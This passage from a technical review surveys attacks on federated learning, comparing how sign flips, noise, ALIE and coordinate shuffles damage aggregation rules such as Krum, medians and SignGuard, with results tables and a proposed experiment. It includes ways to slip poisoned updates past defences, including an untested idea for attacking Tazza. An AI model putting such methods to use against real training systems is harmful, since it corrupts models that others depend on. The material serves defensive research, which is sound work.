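The most informative experiment in the paper removes parts of FedSECA one at a time. FedSECA first measures how often each client's signs agree with those of every other client, and gives more weight to clients that agree with the majority. The server uses these weights in a vote on the sign of each entry, then averages only the values that have the winning sign. Before averaging, it limits the length of each update and the size of each entry, and sets all but the largest tenth of each client's entries to zero.

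Removing the limit on length cut the score under scaling on CIFAR-10 from 0.72 to 0.02 but left the score under IPM at 0.82. When the voting weights were removed instead, the score under IPM fell from 0.82 to 0.02 and the score under scaling stayed at 0.72. These results directly support the theoretical claim that limiting length stops scaling but does not affect reversal.

If two of five clients collude, they need only one honest client with the wrong sign in an entry to win an unweighted vote on it, and such errors are common in noisy gradients. Weighting the votes can prevent this. A client's weight is the number of clients its update agrees with overall, including itself, minus the number it disagrees with, divided by five, with negative values set to zero. If the three honest clients agree with one another overall, each gets $(3-2)/5 = 0.2$. Each colluder agrees only with itself and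 its partner, so it gets zero.

A shuffled update might pass this test. The weight depends only on whether the update's overall sign agreement with an honest update is above or below zero. Shuffling brings that agreement close to zero, but if honest updates have slightly more positive entries than negative ones, or the reverse, the shuffled update keeps the same imbalance and its agreement is slightly above zero. In a vector with a million entries, an imbalance of 53 to 47 would be enough for this to happen reliably, and the attacker would then get as much weight as an honest client. This is a prediction from the formula, and *FedSECA* does not test it.

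### Flips compared with noise of plausible size

Karakulev and colleagues made the opposite choice from the earlier studies and used strong flips with modest noise. Attackers either multiplied their update by −4 or replaced each entry with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was twice the size of the honest entry. That makes the noise about twice as long as an honest update. Each of the 20 clients trained for ten local epochs per round. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5:

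| Rule | Flip, 4 attackers | Noise, 4 attackers | Flip, 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 76% | 10% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85% | 90% | 64% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 89% | 64% |
| Geometric median | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Multi-Krum | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Bayesian aggregation (their own) | 89% | 90% | 88% |

Flips clearly do more damage than noise here. Multi-Krum's strong results fit the prediction that it rejects amplified flips, though the server knew the number of attackers, which gave it an advantage. The Bayesian method does not need that number and estimates the probability that each client is honest. The median's sharp drop between 4 and 8 attackers also agrees with the theory, in which its output for a weak entry falls from $0.71m$ to $0.29m$.

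On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the geometric median with 8 attackers kept 85% accuracy under sign flips but only 61% under noise. This contradicts the theory, in which eight independent noise vectors should largely cancel and the rule should give them less weight because they are longer. Multi-Krum kept 89% under the same noise.

The study also tests a setting in which up to 45% of the clients attack, but only in some rounds. Under sign flips, the median scored 88% in this setting, compared with 64% when 40% of clients attacked in every round. The rounds without attacks evidently let the model recover.

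Karakulev and colleagues call α = 1.0 IID and α = 0.5 non-IID, but the two settings give nearly the same scores under sign flips with 4 attackers. In both, the data is much less skewed than at α = 0.1, where Krum did poorly in the 2023 study, so their good results for Krum do not contradict that study.

### How the ranking depends on strength

The attack strengths the experimenters chose almost entirely determine whether sign flips or noise do more damage to an undefended server, as the table shows for CIFAR-10.

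| Experiment | Flip | Noise | Mean under flips | Mean under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ngai and Voigt, FedSGD, IID | factor −1 | added, standard deviation 0.32 per entry | 57.6% | 10.0% |
| Li, Ngai and Voigt, FedAvg, IID | 50 reversed steps | the same | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Karakulev and colleagues, 4 attackers | factor −4 | in place of the update, twice its length | 10% | 76% |

In theory, when 5 of 20 clients attack, adding noise centred on zero lowers the mean's signal-to-noise ratio as much as a plain sign flip does if the noise is about 3.5 times as long as the typical deviation of an honest update from the average. If that deviation has length 1 in a model with a million parameters, the noise needs a standard deviation of only 0.0035 per entry. The 2023 study used a standard deviation about 90 times as large, so its noise was bound to damage the mean more than a flip did.

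Scaling is harder to rank against the other attacks because only *FedSECA* tests it, and only with a factor of 10. In those experiments, scaling hurt the mean and the trimmed mean at least as much as IPM did on every dataset. It did not hurt Krum, although IPM hurt Krum a great deal.

The studies agree more on how the rules respond than on which attack is worst. Krum and Multi-Krum handle large malicious updates well but have more trouble with small, coordinated ones. The median resists large outliers if they fall evenly on both sides, but does worse when attackers all push in the same direction. With strongly non-IID data, Krum can perform badly even without an attack.

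In both the 2023 study and *FedSECA*, Krum scored higher under an attack called ALIE ("a little is enough") than with no attack. In ALIE, colluding clients take the average of the honest updates, shift it by a small multiple of the updates' spread, and all send nearly the same result. Krum's score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on EuroSAT and from 78.6% to 93.8% on non-IID MNIST with FedSGD. Krum was probably selecting the attackers' updates, which were close to the honest average and so more useful than any single honest client's update.

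## Experiments on what makes a sign flip succeed or fail

The same sign flip can ruin training in one experiment and do almost no damage in another, even when the server uses the same aggregation rule. Much of the difference comes from how noisy the gradients are, whether the server keeps information from earlier rounds, how many steps clients take before they send an update, and how much the clients' data differ.

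### Noisy gradients hide their sign

In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with ten workers, four of whom sent the negative of their gradient. The gradients were very noisy. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images took 500 iterations, which suggests each worker used only about ten images per gradient.

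The table gives test accuracy in percent for plain flips and for flips shrunk to 0.6 of their length. Training with only the six honest workers reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Safeguard is the method the paper proposes, and Zeno is an older rule that tests each gradient on a few validation images.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, plain flip | CIFAR-100, plain flip | CIFAR-10, flip × 0.6 |
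|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.4 | 38.3 | – |
| Krum | 57.0 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Krum, 3 attackers | 70.9 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| Geometric median | 59.7 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22.0 | 2.1 | 21.4 |
| Zeno | 22.4 | 2.6 | 74.5 |
| Safeguard | 92.1 | 68.1 | 89.3 |

Against plain flips, the undefended mean beat every defence except safeguard. The theory for weak signals explains why the mean beat Krum. If Krum picks almost at random, it returns an honest gradient six times in ten and a flipped one four times in ten, so its expected output is $0.2g$. The mean's expected output is also $0.2g$, but averaging ten gradients cuts the noise variance to a tenth. The geometric median did about as badly as Krum because, in this experiment, it had to choose one of the ten submitted gradients.

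Relying on one gradient lowers Krum's accuracy even when the attack is mild. Krum reached 83.2% when the attackers trained on wrong labels, an attack that did not harm safeguard at all. So relying on one gradient probably explains 8 or 9 of the points Krum lost under flips, and the flips explain the other 26.

Krum's guarantee also doesn't cover four attackers among ten workers. With four attackers, Krum adds up four distances per worker, and three of a flipper's four distances can be to other flippers. In units of $V$, the expected scores are 8 for an honest gradient and $8 + 4\rho$ for a flipped one. With three attackers, the scores are 10 and $10 + 12\rho$, so the gap is three times as wide, though still tiny when $\rho$ is small.

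Shrinking the flipped gradients to 0.6 of their length made Krum far worse, with an accuracy of 12.5%, close to random guessing. The theory predicts this. If we ignore the signal, a shrunken flipped gradient scores about 3.5 and an honest gradient 5.4. Krum picks the gradient with the lowest score, so it should select an attacker in every round.

The coordinate-wise median's failure probably has little to do with sign flipping. It scored only about 30% under wrong labels and outdated gradients, two attacks that barely affected safeguard. One possible cause is skewed noise. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values with density $3/x^4$ above 1, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is 1.26 however many clients there are. They consider medians acceptable for ordinary image classification with large batches, where noise is nearly Gaussian, but the batches here had only ten images.

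Zeno scores each gradient by estimating how much a step along it would reduce the loss on a validation batch, then subtracting a small penalty for the gradient's length. It averages the six gradients with the highest scores. Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran it with ten validation images and concluded that this was too few to tell whether a gradient had been flipped.

To see why, write the validation gradient as $g + e_r$ and a worker's gradient as $g + e_i$. For small steps, the score depends on their inner product,

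$$\langle g + e_r,\ g + e_i\rangle = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \langle g, e_i\rangle + \langle e_r, g\rangle + \langle e_r, e_i\rangle,$$

and a flip reverses the sign of the whole expression. Only the first term reliably indicates the original sign, and it equals $\rho V$. If both errors have variance $V$ spread evenly over $D$ directions, the last term has a typical size of $V/\sqrt D$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. At $\rho = 0.01$, the first term is larger only if $D$ exceeds 10,000, whereas noise in neural networks may be concentrated in far fewer directions. For larger steps, the curvature of the loss also affects the score. That effect is the same for a gradient and its negative, so it cannot reveal the sign, but it varies between workers and scrambles the ranking further.

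This does not fully explain Zeno's 22.4%. Six gradients chosen at random would still average $0.2g$, with only slightly more noise than the mean of all ten. Zeno may have selected flipped gradients more often than chance. If it chose about 3.5 of them per round, its output would point slightly backwards for plain flips and slightly forwards for flips at 0.6 of their length. That would fit its two scores.

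### Evidence accumulates over rounds

Safeguard adds up each worker's gradients over many iterations and compares the sums. It looks for a sum that is close to those of more than half the workers and uses it as the reference. The server permanently removes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference and averages the gradients of the rest.

After $t$ iterations with a steady gradient, an honest sum is $tg$ plus noise, and a flipped sum is $-tg$ plus noise. The expected squared distances are

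$$2Vt \ \text{ between two honest workers,}\qquad 2Vt + 4\lVert g\rVert^2t^2 \ \text{ between an honest worker and a flipper.}$$

Their ratio is $1 + 2\rho t$, so adding up 150 iterations has the same effect as raising the signal-to-noise ratio 150-fold.

Safeguard caught all four flippers within 150 iterations, less than a third of the first pass over the data. By then, honest sums were at most 6.9 from the reference, while a flipper's sum could be more than 11 away. If we treat these as typical distances, the ratio of their squares is about 2.5, which implies $\rho \approx 0.005$ for a single gradient. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the true gradient changes direction as the model changes, but it suggests why Krum and Zeno performed close to chance.

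An attacker can stay under the detection threshold by shrinking the flipped gradients. With these scaled to 0.6 of their original length, safeguard detected none of the attackers and averaged all ten gradients, so its 89.3% accuracy is in effect that of plain averaging. The expected update was $0.36g$, so the attackers had to give up much of their effect to stay hidden. On CIFAR-100, the same attack still lowered accuracy by 8 points. At 0.7 of the original length, safeguard sometimes caught the attackers, and accuracy returned to 92.1%.

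Karimireddy and colleagues point out that safeguard excludes a worker only from the next iteration onwards, so one enormous vector can get through and make the model's numbers overflow. They demonstrated this with four of ten workers sending Gaussian noise of standard deviation $10^8$. Centred clipping survived the same attack because it limits each vector before using it. They also objected that safeguard needed different thresholds for different attacks, but the method in the later version of the safeguard paper sets them automatically.

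### Memory has to follow individual clients

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an aggregation rule, even one that remembers earlier rounds, cannot guarantee convergence if its output stays the same when clients swap messages within a round. The proof does not apply to shuffling attacks, which reorder the coordinates of an update rather than the clients.

It compares two training problems with a single parameter $x$ and curvature $\mu$:

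- In the first, all clients are honest. Their gradients usually equal $\mu x$, but with a small probability $q$ a client's gradient is $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt q$. These rare values move the minimum to $\sigma\sqrt q/\mu$.
- In the second, honest gradients always equal $\mu x$ and the minimum is at 0. In each round, the Byzantine clients send as many copies of the rare value as honest clients would have sent in the first problem.

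If $q$ is a sixth of the Byzantine fraction $b$ and there are enough clients, the attackers can continue this throughout training with probability at least 1/2. The server then receives the same collection of messages in both problems. A rule that ignores which client sent each message must give the same answer to both, so it is wrong in at least one. The error in the loss is of order $b\sigma^2/\mu$, and more rounds do not reduce it.

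A server that tracks individual clients can tell the two problems apart, because the rare values come from a changing set of clients in the first problem and always from the same few clients in the second. If attackers could change identity every round, the proof would apply to every algorithm.

Centred clipping is subject to this result when used alone, because the aggregate it carries over from the previous round contains no record of who sent what. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore combine it with momentum, which keeps each client's history separate. They prove that the average squared gradient during training then shrinks towards zero, at a rate proportional to

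$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n + b\right)}$$

over $T$ rounds. For centred clipping, the proof requires that at most 10% of clients are Byzantine.

One set of CIFAR-10 experiments, with 25 workers and batches of 32 images, compared momentum coefficients of 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every experiment. One of the attacks was inner product manipulation (IPM) by 11 workers, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Because IPM relies on collusion, its results are only indirect evidence about workers that flip signs independently.

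### Local steps help or harm depending on what the attacker reverses

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark from the same group as the comparison by Li, Ngai and Voigt. They divided the data among 60 clients and varied the malicious share from 0 to 40%. Their FedSGD experiments ran for 2,000 rounds, and their FedAvg experiments ran for 400 rounds of 20 local steps. As in that comparison, a sign-flipping client performs gradient ascent on the loss at every local step.

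On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, this attack made little difference to any of the six defences, even with 30% of clients malicious. With FedAvg, it disrupted four of the six at 15%. DnC (divide and conquer), which discards updates that lie far along the directions in which updates vary most, failed with only three of the 60 clients (5%) malicious. The original evaluations of DnC and SignGuard reported robustness with up to 20% attackers, but they used FedSGD.

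DnC's failure is hard to explain. In the quadratic model, three climbing clients can reverse the mean of 60 updates if each sends an update more than 19 times as long as an honest one. With 20 steps, updates reach that length when the step size times the curvature is about 0.16. But DnC should easily find such long updates. Numerical trouble is another possible explanation. In noise attacks on the same dataset, Li and colleagues found that the honest clients' gradients had exploded, and that gradient clipping and batch normalisation reduced the problem. They did not report checking for exploding gradients under flips.

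Accuracy under a sign-flipping attack can rise with more local steps. Ergisi and colleagues had attackers negate the finished update, which keeps it the same length as an honest one. With IID CIFAR-10 data and three flippers among ten clients, the mean reached 66.7% accuracy with one local step and 73.4% with ten. Krum, combined with a mixing step explained below, rose from 72.3% to 84.2%, about 1.6 points below its accuracy without an attack. Ten local steps use ten batches, which reduces the noise in each update. Together with the *Blades* results, this suggests that the danger comes from reversing every local step rather than from the number of steps.

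### Differences between clients do not average out

Momentum and safeguard average away the noise from random batches. They don't average away the differences between clients with non-IID data, because these grow in an accumulated sum as fast as the signal does. If $V_h$ is the part of $V$ that comes from these differences, accumulation cannot raise the signal-to-noise ratio above $\lVert g\rVert^2/V_h$.

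In one such experiment, Ergisi and colleagues measured the distances between updates after 100 rounds on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. One flipped update was closer to an honest update than another honest update was, so a rule that selects updates by their closeness to each other would select the wrong one.

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), introduced by *Fixing by Mixing*, changes the updates before a rule sees them. The server replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours, $n - f$ updates in all:

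$$\bar x_k = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S_k} x_i$$

where $S_k$ contains client $k$ and its $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours. This repairs a weakness of Krum and the median, which tend to return something close to a single client's update even when no single client is representative. After mixing, each candidate already combines most of the clients. With non-IID data and no attack, Krum with NNM scored 59.6% under FedSGD, about the same as the mean, whereas Krum alone had scored 10% in the comparison by Li, Ngai and Voigt.

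However, mixing does not identify attackers. With ten clients, three of them flippers, each mixed update averages seven of the original updates. If all seven are honest, the result is the honest average. If all three flipped updates are included, the result is only $g/7$ on average, compared with $0.4g$ for the plain mean.

The next table shows accuracy on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.1), again with three of ten clients flipping signs. FedAvg used ten local steps, and momentum had a coefficient of 0.9. PRODIGY is the paper's own rule.

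| Rule | FedSGD | FedSGD, momentum | FedAvg | FedAvg, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 64.0 |
| NNM + Krum | 54.2 | 32.9 | 67.8 | 39.6 |
| NNM + coordinate-wise median | 54.5 | 43.5 | 67.8 | 58.7 |
| NNM + trimmed mean | 54.7 | 49.1 | 69.3 | 59.2 |
| NNM + geometric median | 55.5 | 48.9 | 69.4 | 51.3 |
| NNM + centred clipping | 50.6 | 46.7 | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| PRODIGY | 52.7 | 38.6 | 61.5 | 46.7 |

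The mean fails without momentum, and all the defences help, but the mean beats every defence when momentum is used. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, momentum raised the mean's score from 3.8% to 81.0% with 6 flippers among 20 clients. With 30 flippers among 100 clients, the mean with momentum scored 87.3% and the best defence scored 82.9%.

Ergisi and colleagues suggest that the mean does well because it favours no direction, whereas a defence sometimes treats flipped updates as honest. That doesn't explain why the mean needs momentum, which leaves the mean's expected direction unchanged. Momentum may help by making training more stable. On a quadratic loss, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 allows step sizes 19 times as large before training diverges, so momentum could damp the swings that flipped updates cause. Ergisi and colleagues did observe strong fluctuations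 under sign flips without momentum.

Momentum affects the defences less consistently. On FEMNIST with 20 clients, it lowered the accuracy of the trimmed mean with NNM from 80.0% to 66.4%. On CIFAR-10 with 4 flippers among 20 clients, it raised the same defence's average accuracy over three runs from 53.9% to 59.0% and reduced the standard deviation from 15 points to 3. Differences of a few points in the table could therefore be due to chance, at least in the columns without momentum.

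PRODIGY was never the best defence against flips in these tests, which follows from its design. It scores each update on how close it is to others, ignoring the nearest neighbours. It multiplies this by a second score, which is lower when an update's closest neighbours are suspiciously alike, then discards the $f$ lowest-scoring updates. This works well against colluders who send nearly identical vectors. Independent flippers each negate a different update, so their updates vary as much as honest ones and the second score does not single them out. With 20 clients and no momentum, PRODIGY scored 60.0%, 46.5% and 36.9% against 2, 4 and 6 flippers, while the trimmed mean with NNM scored 71.2%, 53.9% and 43.9%.

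*SpectralKrum* is designed to reduce the differences between honest clients before comparing them. The server keeps a record of recent aggregates, typically 50, and finds the few dozen directions in which they vary most. It projects each new update onto those directions and runs Krum on the projections to select several updates. It then discards any selected updates that lie too far outside the subspace those directions span and averages the rest.

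The paper reports that this method matched or beat the other defences against sign flips on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, but had no consistent advantage against mislabelled data or colluders whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones. Ordinary Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy across the attacks.

The final filter cannot be what stops a flip. If $U$ is the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the filter measures

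$$\lVert x - UU^\top x\rVert,$$

which is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Any protection must come from running Krum on the projections. If the honest direction lies mostly within the subspace and the differences between clients lie mostly outside it, projection raises the signal-to-noise ratio and makes flips easier to reject. The record of past aggregates also ignores which client sent what, so the impossibility proof of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to *SpectralKrum* too.

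### Whether a sign flip is a weak attack

*SpectralKrum* calls the sign flip a baseline, and Li and colleagues describe it in *Blades* as ineffective against most rules with IID data and FedSGD. In some experiments it does much less harm than ALIE, in which colluders shift the honest average slightly. In the non-IID FedAvg test without momentum, the rules combined with NNM kept 66% to 69% accuracy under sign flips, but only 10% to 24% under ALIE.

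Which attack does more damage can depend on the training method and the defence. In *Blades*, ALIE had a larger effect under FedSGD than under FedAvg, while the climbing version of the sign flip had a larger effect under FedAvg. Ergisi and colleagues name the sign flip as the worst attack against their method, PRODIGY, which kept 66.1% under ALIE and 61.5% under flips in that same non-IID test.

A defence can also look better than it is if a study compares it only with other defences. Allen-Zhu and colleagues left the plain mean out of their plots and gave its 81.4% result in a footnote, although against plain flips the mean beat every earlier defence they tested.

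## Experiments with reordered or sign-rearranged updates

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for "coordinate permutation" and "weight shuffle" turned up no study that tests a coordinate shuffle as a Byzantine attack under the standard aggregation rules. Such a test may exist elsewhere or under another name, such as scrambling or channel shuffling. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from work on defences and privacy.

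### SignGuard counts signs but not where they are

Xu and colleagues built SignGuard mainly to catch ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients submit a slightly shifted copy of the honest average. In a noisy gradient, an entry's average is usually smaller than its spread, so a slight downward shift turns many positive entries negative. The resulting vector is close enough to the honest average to pass distance-based rules, but it has too many negative entries.

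SignGuard therefore checks sign counts as well as length. It groups clients with similar counts using Mean-Shift clustering, which determines the number of groups automatically, and keeps the largest group. The server takes the updates that pass both checks, shortens any that exceed the median length, and averages them.

SignGuard works very well against the ALIE attack. With 10 of 50 clients Byzantine and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum's best accuracy fell to 42.6%, while SignGuard reached 92.9%. It accepted 95% of the honest gradients and none of the malicious ones.

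A shuffled update should still pass SignGuard's filters, since shuffling changes neither its length nor its sign counts. SignGuard counts signs on only a tenth of the coordinates, but ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the sample gives the share of positive entries to within about 0.05 percentage points. The final shortening step doesn't help either, since it acts only on length.

If SignGuard failed to filter out all 10 shuffled updates, the server would keep about $0.8g$ of the honest signal, plus a disturbance at right angles to it. In the same experiments, the plain mean reached 93.2% accuracy without an attack and 79.6% under sign flips, which reduce the honest signal to $0.6g$. A shuffle that SignGuard misses would probably reduce accuracy less than sign flips did under the plain mean.

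The optional cosine feature, which let through only 10% of flipped gradients, should accept more shuffled ones. If an honest gradient has cosine $c$ with the reference, a flipped one has $-c$ and a shuffled one about 0, so the gap the filter has to detect is half as wide for shuffling as for flipping. Under ALIE, the feature also lowered the share of honest gradients that SignGuard accepted from 95% to 77%. Xu and colleagues leave the design of a more reliable similarity measure as an open problem.

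### Rearranging signs while keeping their counts

*Blades* comes closest to testing this weakness. Li and colleagues first confirmed that SignGuard stops ordinary ALIE and MinMax, a related attack that shifts the honest average as far as possible without becoming an outlier. They then modified both attacks by inverting half of the signs while keeping the ratio of positive signs the same, and the modified attacks could get past SignGuard.

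The description is brief, but the attack likely works as follows. Suppose every entry of the honest average is small compared with its spread. Ordinary ALIE pushes all the entries down, so nearly all of them become negative. If the attackers instead push half the entries up and half down, about half end up positive, as in an honest gradient of ResNet-18. Each entry is still as far from its honest value as before, but counting positive and negative entries no longer reveals the attack.

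This result supports the prediction that SignGuard's sign counts cannot detect a shuffle. It is much weaker evidence of how much damage a shuffle would do. Li and colleagues report it in one sentence with no accuracy figure, and their attackers use the mean and spread of the honest updates to stay close to the honest average. A shuffling client knows only its own update, and the vector it sends is nearly perpendicular to the honest direction.

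### Reordering neurons during honest training

In *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, Li and colleagues reordered parameters during federated training and measured the effect on accuracy. All the clients were honest, and the server used plain averaging. They wanted to find out how much harm results when clients' hidden units drift out of alignment.

The reordering moved whole neurons together with all their weights, so by permutation symmetry the client's own model works as before. Li and colleagues checked this on networks trained on three image datasets, and test accuracy stayed the same no matter how many neurons they moved. Any harm in federated training must therefore come from averaging models whose neurons no longer match.

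At each local training step, a client had a small chance of shuffling its neurons. Each shuffle went through the neurons in each hidden layer and, with probability 0.1, swapped each one with a randomly chosen later neuron. The experimenters varied the expected number of shuffles per round of local training. With one expected shuffle, about 84% of neurons were still in place at the end.

Accuracy fell as the number of shuffles rose, even though the data were close to IID (α = 10). On CIFAR-10, 0.2 expected shuffles were enough to lower accuracy to the level of ordinary training on strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1). With that many shuffles, about 3.8% of each client's neurons were out of place on average.

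The shuffles behind that average are spread unevenly across clients. If the expected number of shuffles per client is 0.2, the chance that a client runs none is about $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. In a typical round, then, about 18% of clients return a model with about a fifth of its neurons displaced, and the rest return a correctly ordered one. This resembles a federation with a minority of shuffling attackers, except that the affected clients change each round.

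There is an important difference in what the clients send. The experiment reorders the complete model, whereas a shuffling attack reorders only the change from one round. If a fifth of the neurons in two neighbouring layers move, about 36% of the weights between those layers end up in a different place. Treating the weights as unrelated numbers with an average of zero, the implied update has a length of

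$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.36}\,\lVert w\rVert \approx 0.85\,\lVert w\rVert,$$

where $w$ is the model. An honest round usually changes the model by far less than this. Norm clipping would shorten such an update drastically and Krum would probably reject it, while a shuffled update of honest length would cause neither reaction. The experiment therefore shows that plain averaging is vulnerable to misplaced neurons, but it can't be used to predict the damage from a coordinate shuffle.

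The result also doesn't prove that non-IID data lower accuracy by displacing 3.8% of neurons, since a different cause could lower it by the same amount. Li and colleagues call their method heuristic. When they added fixed position signals that discourage neurons from swapping places, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.8% to 88.5% in one non-IID setting and from 79.8% to 81.9% in another. These gains are useful but modest, so misalignment may explain only part of the loss, or the signals may only partly correct the misalignment.

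### Reordering as a privacy measure

Some systems reorder weights to protect privacy. In Tazza, a system by Lee and colleagues, clients agree on a random seed inside protected hardware, where neither the server nor the client's own operating system can read it. All clients then shuffle the rows and columns of their weight matrices in the same secret order. The column order of one layer becomes the row order of the next, so the network still works on inputs shuffled in the same way.

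A preliminary experiment supports the principle that a shared order does no harm. Lee and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits with the pixels in a fixed scrambled order. Over ten random seeds, its validation accuracy was nearly identical to that of a network trained on normal images. Their federated results show that the complete Tazza system can train well, but they don't isolate the effect of the shuffle, because Tazza also adds noise to the weights and averages clients in separate clusters.

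Tazza is also designed to detect malicious models. Each client uploads at least one shuffled input sample. The server runs the models on these samples and groups clients whose outputs are similar. Lee and colleagues tested this against mislabelled data, noise and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They mention tampering with the shuffling order as another possible attack and expect the clustering to isolate clients that do this. However, both adaptive attacks they tested involve attempts to recover the secret order.

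The permutation symmetry suggests a gap in that defence. A malicious client could renumber its hidden neurons consistently before its weights enter the protected hardware. Its model's outputs would not change, so a check on outputs would not detect this, but the server would average the client's neurons with unrelated ones. The position-aware neurons experiment indicates that this can reduce accuracy. Nobody seems to have tried this attack against Tazza.

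In *FedPerm* (Mozaffari, Marathe and Dice, 2022), every client chooses its own secret permutation in each round. This would make an ordinary average useless, so each client also sends an encrypted description of its permutation. The server uses this to restore the original order under encryption, without learning the permutation or seeing the restored update. In the paper's MNIST experiments, a resource-intensive version reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for ordinary FedAvg. The loss likely comes from the random noise that clients add for privacy, not from the shuffle, which the server reverses exactly.

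The design also limits the server's defenses. Mozaffari and colleagues use norm clipping and state that it is the only robust rule that works without knowing each parameter's true position. SignGuard's sign counts don't need positions either, though the claim holds among the common rules. A shuffle passes both checks, so *FedPerm* would be unusually vulnerable to one. A malicious client could send an encrypted order that differs from the one it used, which would put its entries in the wrong places. The published algorithm doesn't compare the two orders.

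### Shuffling messages between clients

"Shuffling" has another meaning in research on differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that a published result reveals little about any one person. In the shuffle model, clients add noise to their updates and send them to an intermediary called the shuffler, which mixes up the messages so that the server cannot tell who sent which. This anonymity lets clients add less noise for the same level of privacy. The entries inside each message normally stay in order, and *Fingerprint Attack* (2023) notes that shuffling the messages does not change the average the server computes.

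The same holds for every aggregation rule that treats clients alike. If the server receives the same 20 vectors in a different order, the distances between them don't change, and neither does the result of the median or Krum. The distorted distances that *RAIN* warns about come from the noise that clients add. However, mixing up the senders prevents the server from following individual clients over time. Safeguard could no longer add up each worker's gradients, and the impossibility proof by Karimireddy and colleagues would apply to any rule the server used.

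Mozaffari and colleagues describe systems that shuffle each coordinate separately among the clients, so a single message may contain one client's first entry and another client's second. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean give the same result as they would without shuffling, since each coordinate still has the same set of values. But Krum would have to choose among vectors that all mix honest and malicious entries, so it could no longer reject an attacker's update as a whole.

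### A direct test

A controlled experiment could settle most of the open questions about shuffles. *Blades* already lets users supply a function that alters malicious clients' updates after local training and before aggregation, so adding a shuffle would take only a few lines of code.

An experiment with 5 attackers among 20 clients would give results directly comparable with the thresholds derived earlier. The clients should train a convolutional network with FedSGD, on IID data and then on non-IID data. Each attacker would compute its honest gradient and then shuffle its entries across the whole vector, within each layer, or within each filter. Shuffling doesn't change the gradient's norm, so any harm must come from the new order.

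Experiments should also vary how attackers coordinate. Attackers could each draw a separate permutation, apply one shared permutation to their own gradients, or all send copies of a single shuffled vector. They could also redraw the permutation every round or keep the same one throughout. Combined with the three levels of shuffle, these choices give 18 versions of the attack.

Separate runs should also have the same attackers behave honestly, flip signs, or send random noise. The noise should have the same norm as the honest gradient in every layer. Otherwise the experiment would mostly measure the effect of the norm, as many earlier noise tests did. In the flip and noise runs, the attackers should send either independent vectors or identical copies. For aggregation by the mean, it is also useful to run a control in which attackers send only zeros. This removes their share of the signal without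 adding a disturbance, so any further loss under a shuffle must come from the disturbance the shuffle adds.

The theory makes a definite prediction for each of the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Rule | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle and zeros | Mean | Similar progress, with extra noise under the shuffle |
| Fixed and redrawn permutation | Mean | The fixed permutation does more harm |
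| Within-layer shuffle and matched noise | Krum, geometric median | No clear difference |
| Whole-vector and within-layer shuffle | Coordinate-wise median | The whole-vector shuffle suppresses layers with large gradients more |
| Plain SignGuard and its cosine version | SignGuard | The plain version accepts nearly all shuffles and the cosine version rejects some |

A test of seven rules (the mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, the two coordinate-wise rules, the geometric median and centred clipping) and both versions of SignGuard would take about 1,250 runs with three random seeds per setting. This is a realistic size, since *Blades* reports roughly 1,500.

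In every round, the experimenters should record the cosine between the server's output and the honest average, the signal-to-noise ratio, and the client that Krum selects, because a model can fail in several ways that final accuracy alone would not distinguish. They can control the ratio by changing the batch size. At ratios between about 0.22 and 0.44, Krum is predicted to reject identical flips but accept identical shuffles. If it treats both alike, the distance model behind the predictions needs correcting.

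## Convolutional networks: evidence on damage at the level of filters

Distance-based rules treat an update as one long list of numbers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, many of those numbers belong to small filters that the network applies all over an image. This has led to the idea that attackers can damage such networks especially easily through their filters. Parts of that idea have good support, but most of the evidence comes from attacks other than plain sign flips, and none comes from shuffles.

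### How a convolutional layer uses its weights

A convolutional layer reads a stack of images, called channels, and produces a new stack. For a colour photograph, the first layer reads three channels: red, green and blue. The layer keeps its weights in a four-way array $K_{o,c,i,j}$, where $o$ is the output channel, $c$ the input channel, and $i$ and $j$ the row and column within the filter. All the weights that share one value of $o$ form one filter. At each position $(p,q)$ of the image, the filter computes

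$$y_o(p,q) = b_o + \sum_{c,i,j} K_{o,c,i,j}\; x_c(p+i,\,q+j),$$

where $x_c$ is an input channel and $b_o$ is the filter's bias. The values at all positions form the filter's output map. The network then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3×3 and 32 input channels has 64 × 32 × 3 × 3 = 18,432 weights. Corrupting one filter in the previous layer makes one of those channels wrong at every position. All 64 filters use that channel, through 576 of their weights, so the error can reach every feature map the layer produces and every layer after it.

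Errors also spread this way in a perceptron, a network made only of fully connected (dense) layers, because each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. But a corrupted filter passes on a whole map of wrong numbers for each image, rather than the single wrong number passed on by a corrupted unit in a perceptron.

### One filter, negated and reordered

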